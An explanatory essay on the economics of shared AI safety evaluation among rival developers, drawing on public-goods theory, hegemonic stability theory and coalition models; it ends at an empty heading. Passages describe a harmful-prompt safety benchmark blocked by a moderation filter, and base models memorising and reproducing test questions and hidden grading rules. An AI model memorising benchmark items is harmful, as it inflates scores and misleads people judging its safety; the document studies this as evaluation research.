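# Who Provides Shared AI Safety Evaluation and Research Among Competing Developers?

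## What safety work can developers share, and is it a public good?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They make public commitments to safety, but as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out, they are also private companies with an incentive to compete for market share. Each does some safety work, and much of it would help a rival as much as the company that paid for it. For example, a reliable test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon works on any developer's model. This raises the question of who pays for such tests and why a company would share them.

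Organizations other than developers can also provide safety work. Several governments run institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, run safety tests or audit developers' safety practices. Universities do safety research, and charitable funders give grants to both universities and evaluators. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looks at which safety research AI companies are likely to do themselves, which helps governments and philanthropists decide what to support. It suggests that academia might be a good place for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

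Hegemonic stability theory, a well-known theory in international relations, holds that shared goods and a stable order need one dominant state to supply or enforce them. By analogy, a dominant AI company or country might have to pay for shared safety work. The analogy can apply only to safety work that is the kind of good the theory covers, which excludes some of it.

### What a developer can hand over

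A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold, in order to judge risk. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), for example, testers send a model harmful requests, and a second model grades each reply 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer, and 0 for full compliance. The average is the model's safety score. Scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

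Both models scored perfectly because a moderation filter blocked every attack prompt before it reached them, so the test measured the filter.

That filter makes one company's product safer but does not protect a rival's. Any developer, however, could use the prompts, the grading scheme, and the knowledge of how to build a good filter. Similarly, a carmaker can share the design of a crash test but not the roadworthiness of the cars it has sold. Shared safety work can therefore consist only of knowledge and tools that other developers can use.

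### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if a supplier can practically keep people from using it. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, while a club good is excludable but not rival. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how far this framework helps with AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They illustrate the framework with a stable climate as a public good and satellite networks as a club good. Ocean fish are a common good because they are open to everyone but can be exhausted.

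Public goods are prone to free riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it. Suppose a new safety test costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. A developer that builds it alone and publishes it loses $6 million, while one that waits for somebody else to build it gains $4 million. All five may therefore wait, even though the test would be worth $20 million to them in total.

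Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the same reasoning into a small model of benchmarks, the standard tests on which people compare AI systems. Let B be how well a benchmark measures what it should, V(B) the value of that to society, and C(I) the cost of investing an amount I. Society does best by investing until the last unit's benefit equals its cost:

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

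A private producer captures only a share α of the value, with α somewhere between 0 and 1, and therefore stops earlier:

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Underinvestment follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1, so the model doesn't prove much by itself. But the assumption is plausible, because regulators, corporate buyers and rival developers all use benchmark results without having paid for the benchmark. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that much safety research has upfront costs and widely spread benefits, and suggests that exploratory research in particular may be undersupplied.

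How far α falls below 1 must vary with the type of work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a synthesis by AI scientists from several regions, points to research products and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. Where self-interest is not enough, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that government supplement developers' contributions with a subsidy that rises steeply as more of them contribute to the same project.

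The table sorts seven kinds of shared work by the two properties.

| Kind of shared work | Can the supplier keep outsiders out? | Does use wear it out? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public good |
| Open-source testing software | No | No, though somebody must maintain it | Public good |
| Open test sets | No | Yes, when models train on the questions | Common good |
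| Secret test sets | Yes | Slowly, through leaks and as models improve | Club good |
| Access to a model for outside testing | Yes | Partly: computing and staff time are limited | Club good, or private when capacity is short |
| Threat and incident reports | Yes within a closed group, no after publication | No, though they go out of date | Club or public good |
| Common standards | No, once public | No; they gain value as more developers adopt them | Public good |

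Some of these entries are simplified. Blomquist and colleagues say that protocols for responding to incidents have strong public-good features, but few experts can carry them out, and those working for one company are unavailable to others. Access to models is the clearest case of exclusion. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes how outside researchers risk losing their accounts for probing a model's flaws, because probing can break the developer's usage policy. It asks developers to promise voluntarily not to take legal action or terminate accounts over research done in good faith. It also objects to letting the company alone judge good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's terms then did.

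### How training uses up an open test

An open test set is a list of questions, usually with answers, that anyone can download. Developers train models on text from much of the internet, so the questions can end up in the training text. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model score well from memory.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of benchmark leakage. The experiment used four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing past its answer. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The experimenters counted an item as leaked only if the full question and reference answer both matched. By that rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company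 Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of the originals. When every leaked item was marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. The DeepSeek and Tencent models each lost less than two points.

The 16.6-point fall probably overstates how much memorisation helped on those items, since a model may be able to solve a memorised problem anyway. But the strict matching rule also misses any question that leaked in paraphrase. All 20 benchmarks measure capability rather than safety, but there is no obvious reason why a public list of harmful prompts would be harder for a model to memorise than one of programming problems.

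Xiao and Cheng (2026) are less concerned in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They ranked 47 public models on original questions and on paraphrases of them, because memorising the original wording should help only with the original questions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect cheating, since one model that researchers had deliberately trained on the test fell 17 places on a set of mathematics problems. But the 47 models are now old, from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen1.5 generations, and the ERNIE result shows what happens when one model has memorised far more than its peers.

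Even if Xiao and Cheng are right about rankings, contamination is still a problem for safety decisions. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know its actual level of performance, and contamination distorts that level even when it raises every model's score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Reading or running an open test set takes nothing from the next user. Training a model on it, however, makes that model's score unreliable, and outsiders can't tell which models have seen the test. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) notes that evaluation sets are often public while training sets are often private, which makes it hard for the public to verify any score. Once people doubt some scores, they have reason to doubt them all, including those of a developer that took care to keep the test out of its training data.

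One remedy is to keep writing new questions. *AIR-BENCH Live* rewrites a 2024 safety test and compares models on both versions, in English. Two models did slightly better on the new prompts, two stayed at 1.00, and the rest did worse. The gap doesn't show whether the old prompts had leaked or the new ones are simply harder. Either way, someone has to fund repeated rewrites.

### Why a secret test is a club good

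The other remedy is to hide the questions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), benchmarks commonly have a public set for quick experiments and a private one that commercial developers cannot freely access. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists partly open sets, some released without answers and others open only to academic researchers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions having a trusted third party hold the questions and run the tests, but favors publishing test data in a form that models cannot learn from. If that worked, an open test set would no longer lose its value with use and would become a true public good.

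A secret test is a club good, because its holder can run it on many models and can refuse to run it on any given one. The holder can charge developers to have their models tested, which helps fund the work. But developers outside the club can't use the test, and nobody outside can check whether its questions are good. Esposito and Zhang propose hiding the questions currently in use and publishing nearly everything else, including the evaluators' credentials and the checks for contamination.

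Keeping a benchmark secret slows its loss of value but doesn't prevent it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private clinical genomics test built from published case reports. Although the test never leaks, the model can retrieve the answers from the case reports, which are already in its training data. A secret test also has to stay isolated, which is difficult when testing a model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports possible signs that hidden material has leaked. One task called for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro included all four vocal ranges that the grading checked but the instructions omitted. When the model worked on tasks normally, an automatic judge found traces of such hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

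And models improve. In the model that Esposito and Zhang build, the power of one question to tell systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c the capability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, the question's exposure to training or to deliberate optimisation. The function φ peaks where difficulty matches capability. Secrecy keeps z low but does nothing about c, so a perfectly kept secret still loses its use once every leading model can answer it. Replacements need scarce experts. On micro1, a platform that hires out professionals for this kind of work, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points above that for the easiest. The figure comes from a firm in the business, and it shows that hard questions are expensive to write, which is some way short of showing that society buys too few of them.

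### Is AI safety as a whole a global public good?

Scientists and diplomats have applied the term "public good" to much more than tests. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao called for AI safety to be recognized as a global public good. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed their recommendations. One was that states, philanthropists and companies should finance research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

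Blomquist and colleagues compared the Venice statement with three other documents from the same year and found that "public good" meant something different in each. The Venice statement used the term for safety protocols and ways to verify them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, used it for scientific knowledge. A Chinese report used it for the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body used it for several of these things. Blomquist and colleagues think the knowledge safety research produces often behaves like a public good, while the computing power, money and skilled people it requires are rival and excludable. They add that some safety work depends on its weakest contributor and some on a single breakthrough, so no single policy will suit all of it.

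They also have doubts about the "public good" label. People now hold the leading developers and states responsible for safety, and that responsibility may weaken if everyone shares it. Poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to technology they have barely begun to use. Companies may spend less on research if they must pay for it and then share the results.

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", which is the doubt most relevant to sharing between rivals. Better tools for seeing inside a model can improve oversight but can also help someone build a stronger model, so a developer that publishes them may be helping a competitor. They try to list which work can be separated from capability and which can't. Evaluation frameworks are on both lists, because ordinary safety testing is separable but evaluation that needs sophisticated AI reasoning is not. They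 support these claims with arguments, many of them by analogy with climate and health policy, and don't measure how often any of the problems occurs.

Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues had made a narrower argument about training data that makes models safer, such as records of which answers human raters judged less harmful. This data is expensive to collect. They argue that because safety is a public good, developers have an incentive to cut corners and free ride on data others collect, and that those who spend time collecting it may lose ground to those who don't. They propose a public trust that would pay for the data and publish it.

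The argument conflates the benefit of living among safe AI systems, which nobody can be excluded from, with the safety data itself, which a developer can easily keep private. Rivals can free ride on the data only after its owner releases it. A developer that keeps its data private still has a reason to spend too little on it, because third parties who would be spared harm don't pay for that benefit, but this is a different problem from rivals using the work for free. Chan and colleagues also concede that the competitive penalty depends on customers. If customers abandoned unsafe products, a developer would have its own commercial reason to pay for the data. Chan and colleagues think it plausible that many customers would stay, because the products remain useful.

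## What does hegemonic stability theory claim, and how well has it held up?

Hegemonic stability theory began as an explanation of the Great Depression. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, calls the economist Charles Kindleberger its father for his 1973 book *The World in Depression*. Kindleberger blamed the instability of the world economy between the wars on the lack of a dominant power willing and able to steady it. In his account, quoted by the Independent Institute, such a power keeps its market fairly open to goods that sellers are desperate to unload, makes long-term loans abroad when business is slack, and lends in a panic when nobody else will. Britain had played this role before the First World War, but Kindleberger argued that from 1929 to 1931 it was no longer able to and the United States was unwilling. Writers on international politics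 now call it a "Kindleberger trap" when the old leader can no longer provide shared goods and the new one doesn't step in.

The case for a single leader is based on free riding. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) summarizes the argument that a small country, knowing its contribution to a stable world economy will barely change the outcome, relies on others to contribute. If all countries are small or medium-sized, they all do this. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

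He took the reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. In the earlier example, a $10 million safety test is worth $4 million to each of five developers. If one of them were big enough to gain $12 million from the test, it would build the test alone and come out $2 million ahead. Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group. The big developer would pay the whole cost but get only 43% of the total benefit.

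This shows that one big beneficiary is enough, but a group may not need one, since five developers with $4 million each at stake could still sign a contract to split the bill. Kindleberger's claim that there must be "one stabilizer" therefore also depends on countries of similar size being unable to organise themselves. Much of the later argument is about that assumption.

### Leaders who pay and leaders who make others pay

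The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner developed their own versions of the theory in the mid-1970s. They accepted the argument about free riding but, as Webb and Krasner recount, put more weight on power and security. A dominant country gains income, growth and influence from open trade at little risk to its own social stability. It therefore wants other countries to open their markets, and it has the economic and military means to tempt or force them to.

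Kindleberger assumed that all countries want a stable, open economy and merely fail to organise it, but Gilpin and Krasner didn't. Open trade can make two countries richer and still leave one weaker relative to the other, so a powerful country that fears for its security may reject it. Blomquist and colleagues warned that some safety tools also help to build stronger models, and rival developers can face the same problem with these tools. A developer could gain from sharing one and still refuse, because a competitor would gain more.

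Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. A benevolent leader pays for the good itself, because it gains enough from it to justify the expense, and lets the others free-ride. A coercive leader makes the others pay, much as a government collects taxes. Small countries do very well under a benevolent leader, but under a coercive one they may pay more than the good is worth to them. The claim that a hegemon is good for everybody therefore requires a benevolent leader, or at least a coercive one that doesn't overcharge.

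Krasner's leader can do either. Gilpin's is closer to the coercive kind. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) describes Gilpin as arguing that dominant powers build international institutions around their own interests.

### What happened when the American lead shrank

Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, describes how American scholars focused on hegemony when US postwar dominance appeared to be fading. Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all expected instability and closed markets to follow. They did not think that the United States, Western Europe and Japan could jointly sustain the system.

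Webb and Krasner checked the forecast about fifteen years later. Krasner was assessing his own earlier work, and he was fairly critical of it. The American lead had shrunk. The US share of output in the OECD, a group of industrial countries, fell from 57.7% in 1953 to 40.4% in 1970, and its share of the world's monetary reserves fell from 50.1% in 1950 to 15.5% in 1970. After that, the US position mostly levelled off.

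Markets stayed open even as American power declined. World trade grew by 9.0% a year in the 1960s, when output grew by 6.2%. Both slowed later, but trade still grew faster than output between 1980 and 1987, at 2.9% a year against 2.1%. Net international bank credit rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985. Governments also agreed a further round of tariff cuts in the late 1970s, after the decline had begun. Trade can grow for reasons unrelated to who leads, such as cheaper shipping, but governments chose to cut tariffs.

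Other evidence fits the theory better. In 1967 Arab oil exporters tried a cutback and an embargo, and failed. They succeeded after the 1973 war because the United States had become a net importer and no longer had spare oil to make up the difference. Between 1971 and 1973, the United States also abandoned the system of fixed exchange rates. The evidence on trade barriers other than tariffs, such as import quotas, is harder to interpret. In OECD countries, products restricted by these barriers made up 20% of consumption of manufactured goods in 1980 and 30% in 1983, but nobody had comparable figures for the 1950s.

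Webb and Krasner concluded that the world economy had performed better than one would expect if stability requires a hegemon and the United States was no longer one. Defenders of the theory can reply that the United States was still a hegemon, since its economy in the 1980s was by far the largest in the world. They can also argue that laws and vested interests outlast the power behind them, so the collapse comes late, but nobody had worked out how late. Even the theory's founders disagreed about when the decline began: Krasner dated it from as early as 1960, Gilpin from after the mid-1960s, and Kindleberger from some point between 1963 and 1971. Without a fixed date for the decline or a fixed length for the delay, the theory can be made to fit almost any record.

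Kindleberger's own version may not have been properly tested. He cared most about crises, and in the early 1980s the United States was still keeping its market open and lending to developing countries that could not pay their debts.

Stone and colleagues describe the results of other scholars' tests on trade as mixed, and they call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited". Part of the problem is that it generalises from only two cases, Victorian Britain and the United States after the Second World War. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, cited research that cast doubt on even the British case.

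### Can countries manage without a leader?

Snidal challenged the assumption that countries of similar size can't act together. In his simple models, countries may reach an outcome that is better for the group and more fairly divided after the leader declines, a result "completely at odds" with the theory. The intuition is that as the leader's relative weight shrinks, several mid-sized countries come to matter enough that each would rather contribute than let the effort fail. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but called his defence of it ill-founded, and offered a different model to support the conclusion.

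The political scientist John Conybeare doubted that a dominant country would want to be generous. A country that buys a large share of the world's exports can push down the price foreign sellers accept by taxing its imports, so it may have more to gain than any other country from exploiting its trading partners. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that a leader who expects to deal with the same countries for a long time has a reputation to protect. She also cited estimates of what Britain lost by choosing free trade over the tariff that would have served it best. One put the loss at no more than 4% of national income, and another at about 0.5% in the very short run. When the second estimate included the tariff cuts other countries made in response, Britain gained overall.

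Critics also questioned whether open trade is a public good. A country can open its market to some partners and not others, and China waited a long time to join the World Trade Organization. Stone and colleagues credit Gowa with observing that much international cooperation looks more like a private good, but she still thought the critics had overstated their case. She argued that the theory's assumptions, though simplified, captured real obstacles to free trade, such as states not knowing what others know. She thought the theory's biggest flaw was neglecting the politics of trade between states with no government above them.

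Sometimes a good is public only because its suppliers chose to make it public. Under the "most favoured nation" rule, a country that cuts a tariff for one trading partner must cut it for all the others covered by the rule. Stone and colleagues, following the political scientist Kenneth Oye, argue that governments chose this rule and that small countries can free ride because of it. A developer that publishes a safety test makes a similar choice, since it could have kept the test secret.

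Keohane objected that the theory explains only the supply of cooperation. It doesn't explain why governments demand "regimes", the shared rules and procedures that they expect one another to follow in an area such as trade. He started from the economist Ronald Coase's result that parties can bargain to an efficient outcome without a regime if the law settles who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining takes no time or money. None of these conditions holds in world politics. A regime helps by making it easier to reach agreements and to learn what others are doing.

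In his 1984 book *After Hegemony*, Keohane argued that cooperation could outlast the leader. He drew on the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in a single round but may cooperate if the players expect to meet again. His argument departs from the old theory less than it seems to, because he still thought that hegemons create the institutions. A leader may therefore be needed to start cooperation, even if cooperation can then continue without one.

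### A model in which the leader sets the terms

Stone and colleagues combined the public good and the repeated dealings in one model. It has a leader of size L and several smaller countries, each with its own size w. In each round the leader picks a coalition and demands a level of effort, a, which is the same for every member including itself. A member of size w that makes this effort adds w × aᵇ to the good, with b below 1, and pays a cost of aᶜ, with c above 1. A bigger country therefore gets more out of the same effort. If the leader's partners have a combined size of C, the total supply is

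Q = (C + L) × aᵇ

Every country enjoys Q, whether or not it contributed, and each contributor ends the round with Q − aᶜ. If a member cheats by contributing nothing, the whole coalition stops work for T rounds and then starts again. A member of size w stays honest if

(Q − aᶜ) / (1 − δ) ≥ Q − w × aᵇ + δᵀ⁺¹ × (Q − aᶜ) / (1 − δ)

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now. The left side is the value of contributing forever. The right side is the value of one round of free riding, then T rounds with nothing, then cooperation again. A small member that cheats saves the full cost aᶜ but barely reduces the supply, so the smallest members drop out first as the leader demands more effort.

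The threat to stop work must also be believable. The leader could always carry on without the cheat, so it has to prefer T rounds of nothing to losing that member's contribution forever:

δᵀ × (Q − aᶜ) ≥ Q − aᶜ − w × aᵇ

This condition is hard for a large leader to meet. The leader provides so much of the good that stopping would hurt the leader itself, and it would hardly miss a small member. Small countries know this, so they free-ride.

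In one worked example, the leader has a size of 0.86 and the other five countries have sizes of 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85. If all five take part, the leader can demand an effort of 13.89. If it lets the smallest drop out, it can demand 14.98, and total supply rises from 23.79 to 25.12. The leader lets it drop out, though its own payoff hardly changes (7.958 against 7.955). In another example, the smallest country has a size of 0.12, and the leader keeps every country in.

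Because the result depends on the mix of country sizes, Stone and colleagues also ran simulations. They drew 2,000 random sets of countries for each of 25 patterns of size, held the combined size of the smaller countries at 2, and increased the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. The table gives average results for leader sizes of 0.65 and 1.

| Smaller countries | Effort demanded: smaller leader | Effort demanded: larger leader | Coalition size: smaller leader | Coalition size: larger leader |
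|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, mostly very small | 1.80 | 2.86 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Fewer, with an even spread of sizes | 5.04 | 7.40 | 1.25 | 1.09 |

A larger leader thus forms a narrower coalition that contributes more. Stone and colleagues present this as a rejection of the traditional theory, in which a dominant state brings about broad cooperation. However, their numbers seem to support Kindleberger on the amount supplied. The formula for Q, applied to the averages, shows total supply rising by more than half in both rows as the leader grows. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages, and part of the rise comes from adding a bigger leader to the same group of followers.

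The leader can also exclude non-contributors at a fixed cost. Everybody then prefers to contribute, so the leader no longer has to make threats. Larger leaders find this more attractive because they lose more from free riding. For developers, the equivalent might be a secret safety test that only paying members can use.

In the model, a leader that keeps the good public can invest in an institution that lets countries respond to cheating after one round instead of two. This makes cheating less tempting, brings in smaller members, and lets the leader demand more. Only leaders above a certain size will invest in one. Some that would otherwise exclude free riders build an institution instead, but the very largest still prefer to exclude them unless doing so costs too much.

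This leaves Stone and colleagues to explain why the United States built open institutions after the Second World War, when it was most dominant and the model predicts it would shut others out. They answer that the Cold War made excluding allies far too damaging. That may be right, but nobody measured the damage in advance, and any open regime can be explained by assuming that exclusion would have done enough damage. The trade codes of the late 1970s pose the opposite problem. Webb and Krasner note that only signatories were entitled to the benefits, yet the American lead had shrunk by then.

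Two assumptions limit how far the model counts against the older theory. The first is that every member must make the same effort. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a leader could get everyone to take part if it could set a separate quota for each country, but they think this is unrealistic because most international agreements use general rules. The second is that no country, including the leader, gains by contributing alone, which rules out Olson's privileged group. The model covers only leaders that need partners, so it can't refute the claim that a big enough leader would contribute alone. Stone and colleagues also say that their finding that larger leaders get deeper cooperation has yet to be tested.

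### From states to developers

All of this is a theory about states. Applying it to AI developers is an extension, and some of it doesn't carry over.

Unlike states, developers have a government above them, which can tax them, subsidise them or order them to run tests. Courts can enforce a contract to split the cost of a test, which removes one of the obstacles that Keohane described. But competition law may make rivals wary of agreements that would be routine between countries. Governments and charities can also pay for safety work themselves, whereas Kindleberger's world economy had no such outside supplier. An industry with one dominant developer might therefore have plenty of shared safety work that the developer did nothing to provide.

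A leading developer also differs from a leading state in its motives and its means of pressure. A trading nation usually gains when its partners prosper, because they buy more from it, whereas a developer may lose customers when a rival prospers. A developer has no army or reserve currency to pressure others with, though it may control models, computing power or money that they need. The models of repeated dealings also work best when the same players expect to meet for a long time. If a different developer takes the lead every few months, each leader has less reason to invest in an institution whose benefits come slowly.

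It isn't obvious what should count as size, either. Revenue, computing power, number of users and the capability of the best model could each give a different leader. With that caveat, the theory makes four predictions about developers that evidence could contradict:

1. Developers supply more shared safety work when one of them is further ahead of the rest. The thing to measure is the amount of useful work, since a larger leader may get more of it from fewer contributors.

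2. The leader pays more than its share. A developer with 40% of the industry's revenue that funds 40% of the shared work is only paying in proportion.

3. A coercive leader makes others pay. It might attach conditions to something they need, or win a law that binds them. It isn't enough that smaller developers contribute, because they may have had their own reasons. They must be contributing because of the pressure.

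4. Supply falls when the lead slips. Snidal's argument allows for the opposite, and in the model of Stone and colleagues more members join as the leader shrinks, though each does less. Anyone testing this has to say beforehand how long the fall should take, or the theory can escape in the same way as it did over American decline.

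## What do other public-goods models predict for a few comparable developers?

In hegemonic stability theory, the supply of shared goods depends on how dominant one actor is. Economists have a simpler model with no leader, threats or agreements. Each member of a group decides independently how much to contribute, treating everyone else's contributions as fixed. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that this model has exactly one Nash equilibrium under very weak assumptions. A Nash equilibrium here is a set of contributions in which no member would want to change their own if the others stayed the same.

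Applied to AI developers, this model lends considerable support to the case for a dominant supplier. Models in which developers can make agreements offer a stronger case for a few comparable developers.

### What developers give when each decides alone

Suppose a developer values an amount G of shared safety work at 2a√G, where a measures its interest in the work, and each unit costs 1. The numbers in this example, and in all the examples about developers below, are invented. Because of the square root, each further unit is worth less than the one before. A developer keeps paying until the next unit is worth just what it costs:

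a / √G = 1

A developer acting alone therefore stops at G = a².

Five equal developers with a = 1 each want a total of one unit, so none has a reason to add more once the industry reaches G = 1. Suppose instead that one developer has a = 3 and the other four have a = 0.5, which keeps total interest the same. The large developer provides 9 units, and the small ones give nothing because they would have stopped at a total of 0.25. For either group as a whole, the next unit is worth 5/√G, so the best total is 25.

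Net benefits total 9 for the equal developers and 21 for the uneven industry, out of a possible 25. This illustrates Kindleberger's argument. The small developers in the uneven industry each gain 3 without contributing anything.

A modest lead may not have the same effect. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers what happens when one party can commit to its contribution before the others choose theirs. In the example, a developer with a = 1.5 among others with a = 1 nets 2.25 if it pays for the 2.25 units it wants. If it commits to giving nothing, the others supply one unit and it nets 3. It therefore gives nothing, and the total falls from 2.25 units to 1. A developer that can commit first pays only if its interest is more than twice that of the next most interested developer.

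*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment, based on Varian's theory, in which pairs of people behaved less ruthlessly than the theory predicts. As the theory predicts, they gave less in total when they gave in sequence than when they gave at the same time. But people who gave second sometimes punished a stingy partner by giving less than was in their own interest. This led those who gave first to give more, and moving first brought no advantage. The experiment doesn't show whether companies would accept a loss to punish a rival.

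So far the developers have differed in how much they care about safety work. They can also differ in how much money they have, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian found a surprising result for that case. Suppose first that five developers each have a budget of 12, and each values a 1% rise in shared work as much as a 1% rise in what it keeps. Each then gives until the amount it keeps equals the total supply of shared work, so each gives 2 and keeps 10, and the total supply is 10.

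If money moves from four of the developers to a leader, raising the leader's budget from 12 to 20, the leader gives more, the others cut back by exactly as much, and the total stays at 10. When the leader has 20, the others have 10 each and have stopped giving. Only beyond that point does the total grow, by half of every extra unit the leader receives. If the leader has 40 and the others have 5 each, the total is 20.

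Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that, in general, small transfers of wealth between contributors leave the supply unchanged, while larger ones change who contributes and so change the supply. The prediction that developers supply more shared work when one of them is further ahead therefore holds in this model only once the smaller developers have stopped contributing. If a study found that moderate leads made no difference, that wouldn't be evidence against a dominant supplier, because the leads may have been too small.

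Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review a further result that favours concentration. Three people benefit from a public good, but only one pays for it. If the other two each give the payer a dollar, the payer will spend some of that money on the good. If the extra amount of the good is worth more than a dollar to each giver, everybody gains. But the two givers must first agree to hand over the money, and a group that can organise this could probably also organise buying the good directly.

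Developers could reach the best total by splitting the cost of each unit. If the five equal developers each pay a fifth of whatever they buy, one more unit costs each of them 0.2. They all want to keep buying until 1/√G = 0.2, which gives G = 25. Each pays 5 and nets 5, compared with an average net of 1.8 when they decide alone. The uneven industry can also reach 25 if the large developer pays 60% and the others pay 10% each. But a developer whose share depends on its interest has a reason to understate that interest.

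So a few comparable developers can do far better than one dominant developer acting alone (25 units versus 9) if they can make an agreement and keep everyone in it.

### How many developers must pay?

An agreement to provide a public good may not need everyone to join. The smallest group whose members gain by paying for the good together, even while others free ride, is called a k-group or smallest viable coalition. Snidal's argument that several mid-sized countries can replace a leader is based on this idea.

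Here, the safety test from the earlier example is a whole suite that costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. They get no suite unless they cover the full cost. No developer will pay alone, and two sharing the cost would lose $1 million each. If three share it, each pays $3.33 million and comes out $0.67 million ahead, while the other two get the suite free and gain $4 million each.

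*Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) uses two standard tests of whether a coalition will last: no member wants to leave, and no outsider wants to join. The coalition of three passes both. If one member leaves, the other two would lose money by building the suite, so they won't build it, and the one that left gets nothing instead of 0.67. A fourth developer would gain 1.5 by joining, but it gains 4 by staying out.

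Unlike the large leader in the model of Stone and colleagues, the members don't need to threaten anybody. The suite becomes a bad deal if any one of the three leaves, so each member can see that its own payment is essential. But this is true only until the money is spent, and a member will withdraw after the others have built the suite if it can. The developers therefore need a contract or payment in advance.

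The example leaves out competition. A free-riding rival can spend the money it saves on winning customers. We can model this lost advantage by subtracting 0.5 from every payer's payoff for each free rider.

| Developers paying | Cost to each | Net gain to each, no rivalry | Net gain to each, with rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | −6.00 | −8.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | −2.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
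| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Three payers are no longer enough, because the two free riders together reduce each payer's gain by 1, leaving each payer with a loss of 0.33. Four payers gain 1 each, and that coalition is also stable. If one of the four left, the other three would drop the project, and the gain of the one that left would fall from 1 to 0. The fifth developer has no reason to join, because it gains at least 4 by staying out and would gain only 2 by joining.

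The five developers would be better off as a group if they all paid, because the lost advantage would disappear. Four of them could afford to pay the fifth to join, but every member could then demand the same payment. Caparrós and Finus test whether a coalition can meet such demands by adding up what each member would get by leaving alone and comparing the sum with what the coalition has to share. Here, any one of the five could leave, let the other four build the suite, and gain 4, so satisfying all five would take 20, but the group has only 10 to share.

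Stronger rivalry can make the full coalition stable. If each free rider costs every payer 2 instead of 0.5, even four payers lose money, so the suite needs all five. Nobody can free ride, because one refusal stops the project. This also makes the coalition fragile, since a single developer that stays out for an unrelated reason, such as legal worries or a dispute between executives, ends the project for everyone.

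If the payers can exclude outsiders, as they could with a secret test set, outsiders gain nothing from the suite and the payers no longer lose any advantage to them. Three payers are then again enough to start. A fourth developer gains 1.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins, and so does the fifth. All five then pay 2 and gain 2, and none wants to leave.

Caparrós and Finus describe the same contrast in coalition research generally. Agreements that benefit outsiders usually stay small. When the benefits go only to members, as in some research partnerships between competing firms, outsiders want to join, and most models predict that all of them will. Most of that work assumes that the players are identical, as this example does.

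The members may not want to admit every developer, though. When a fifth developer joins, each of the other four saves 0.5. If denying it the suite gives each member a commercial edge worth more than 0.5, the four will refuse to admit it. The fifth developer will then keep releasing models without the better testing the others have paid for.

If developers behave as these examples suggest, a shared project that is open to everyone should have only about as many funders as it needs, so losing one should put it at risk. A members-only project should grow towards including the whole industry unless its members block newcomers. If a project carries on easily after losing a funder, the developers funding it probably had a further reason to do so, such as reputation.

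### How the type of safety work changes the answer

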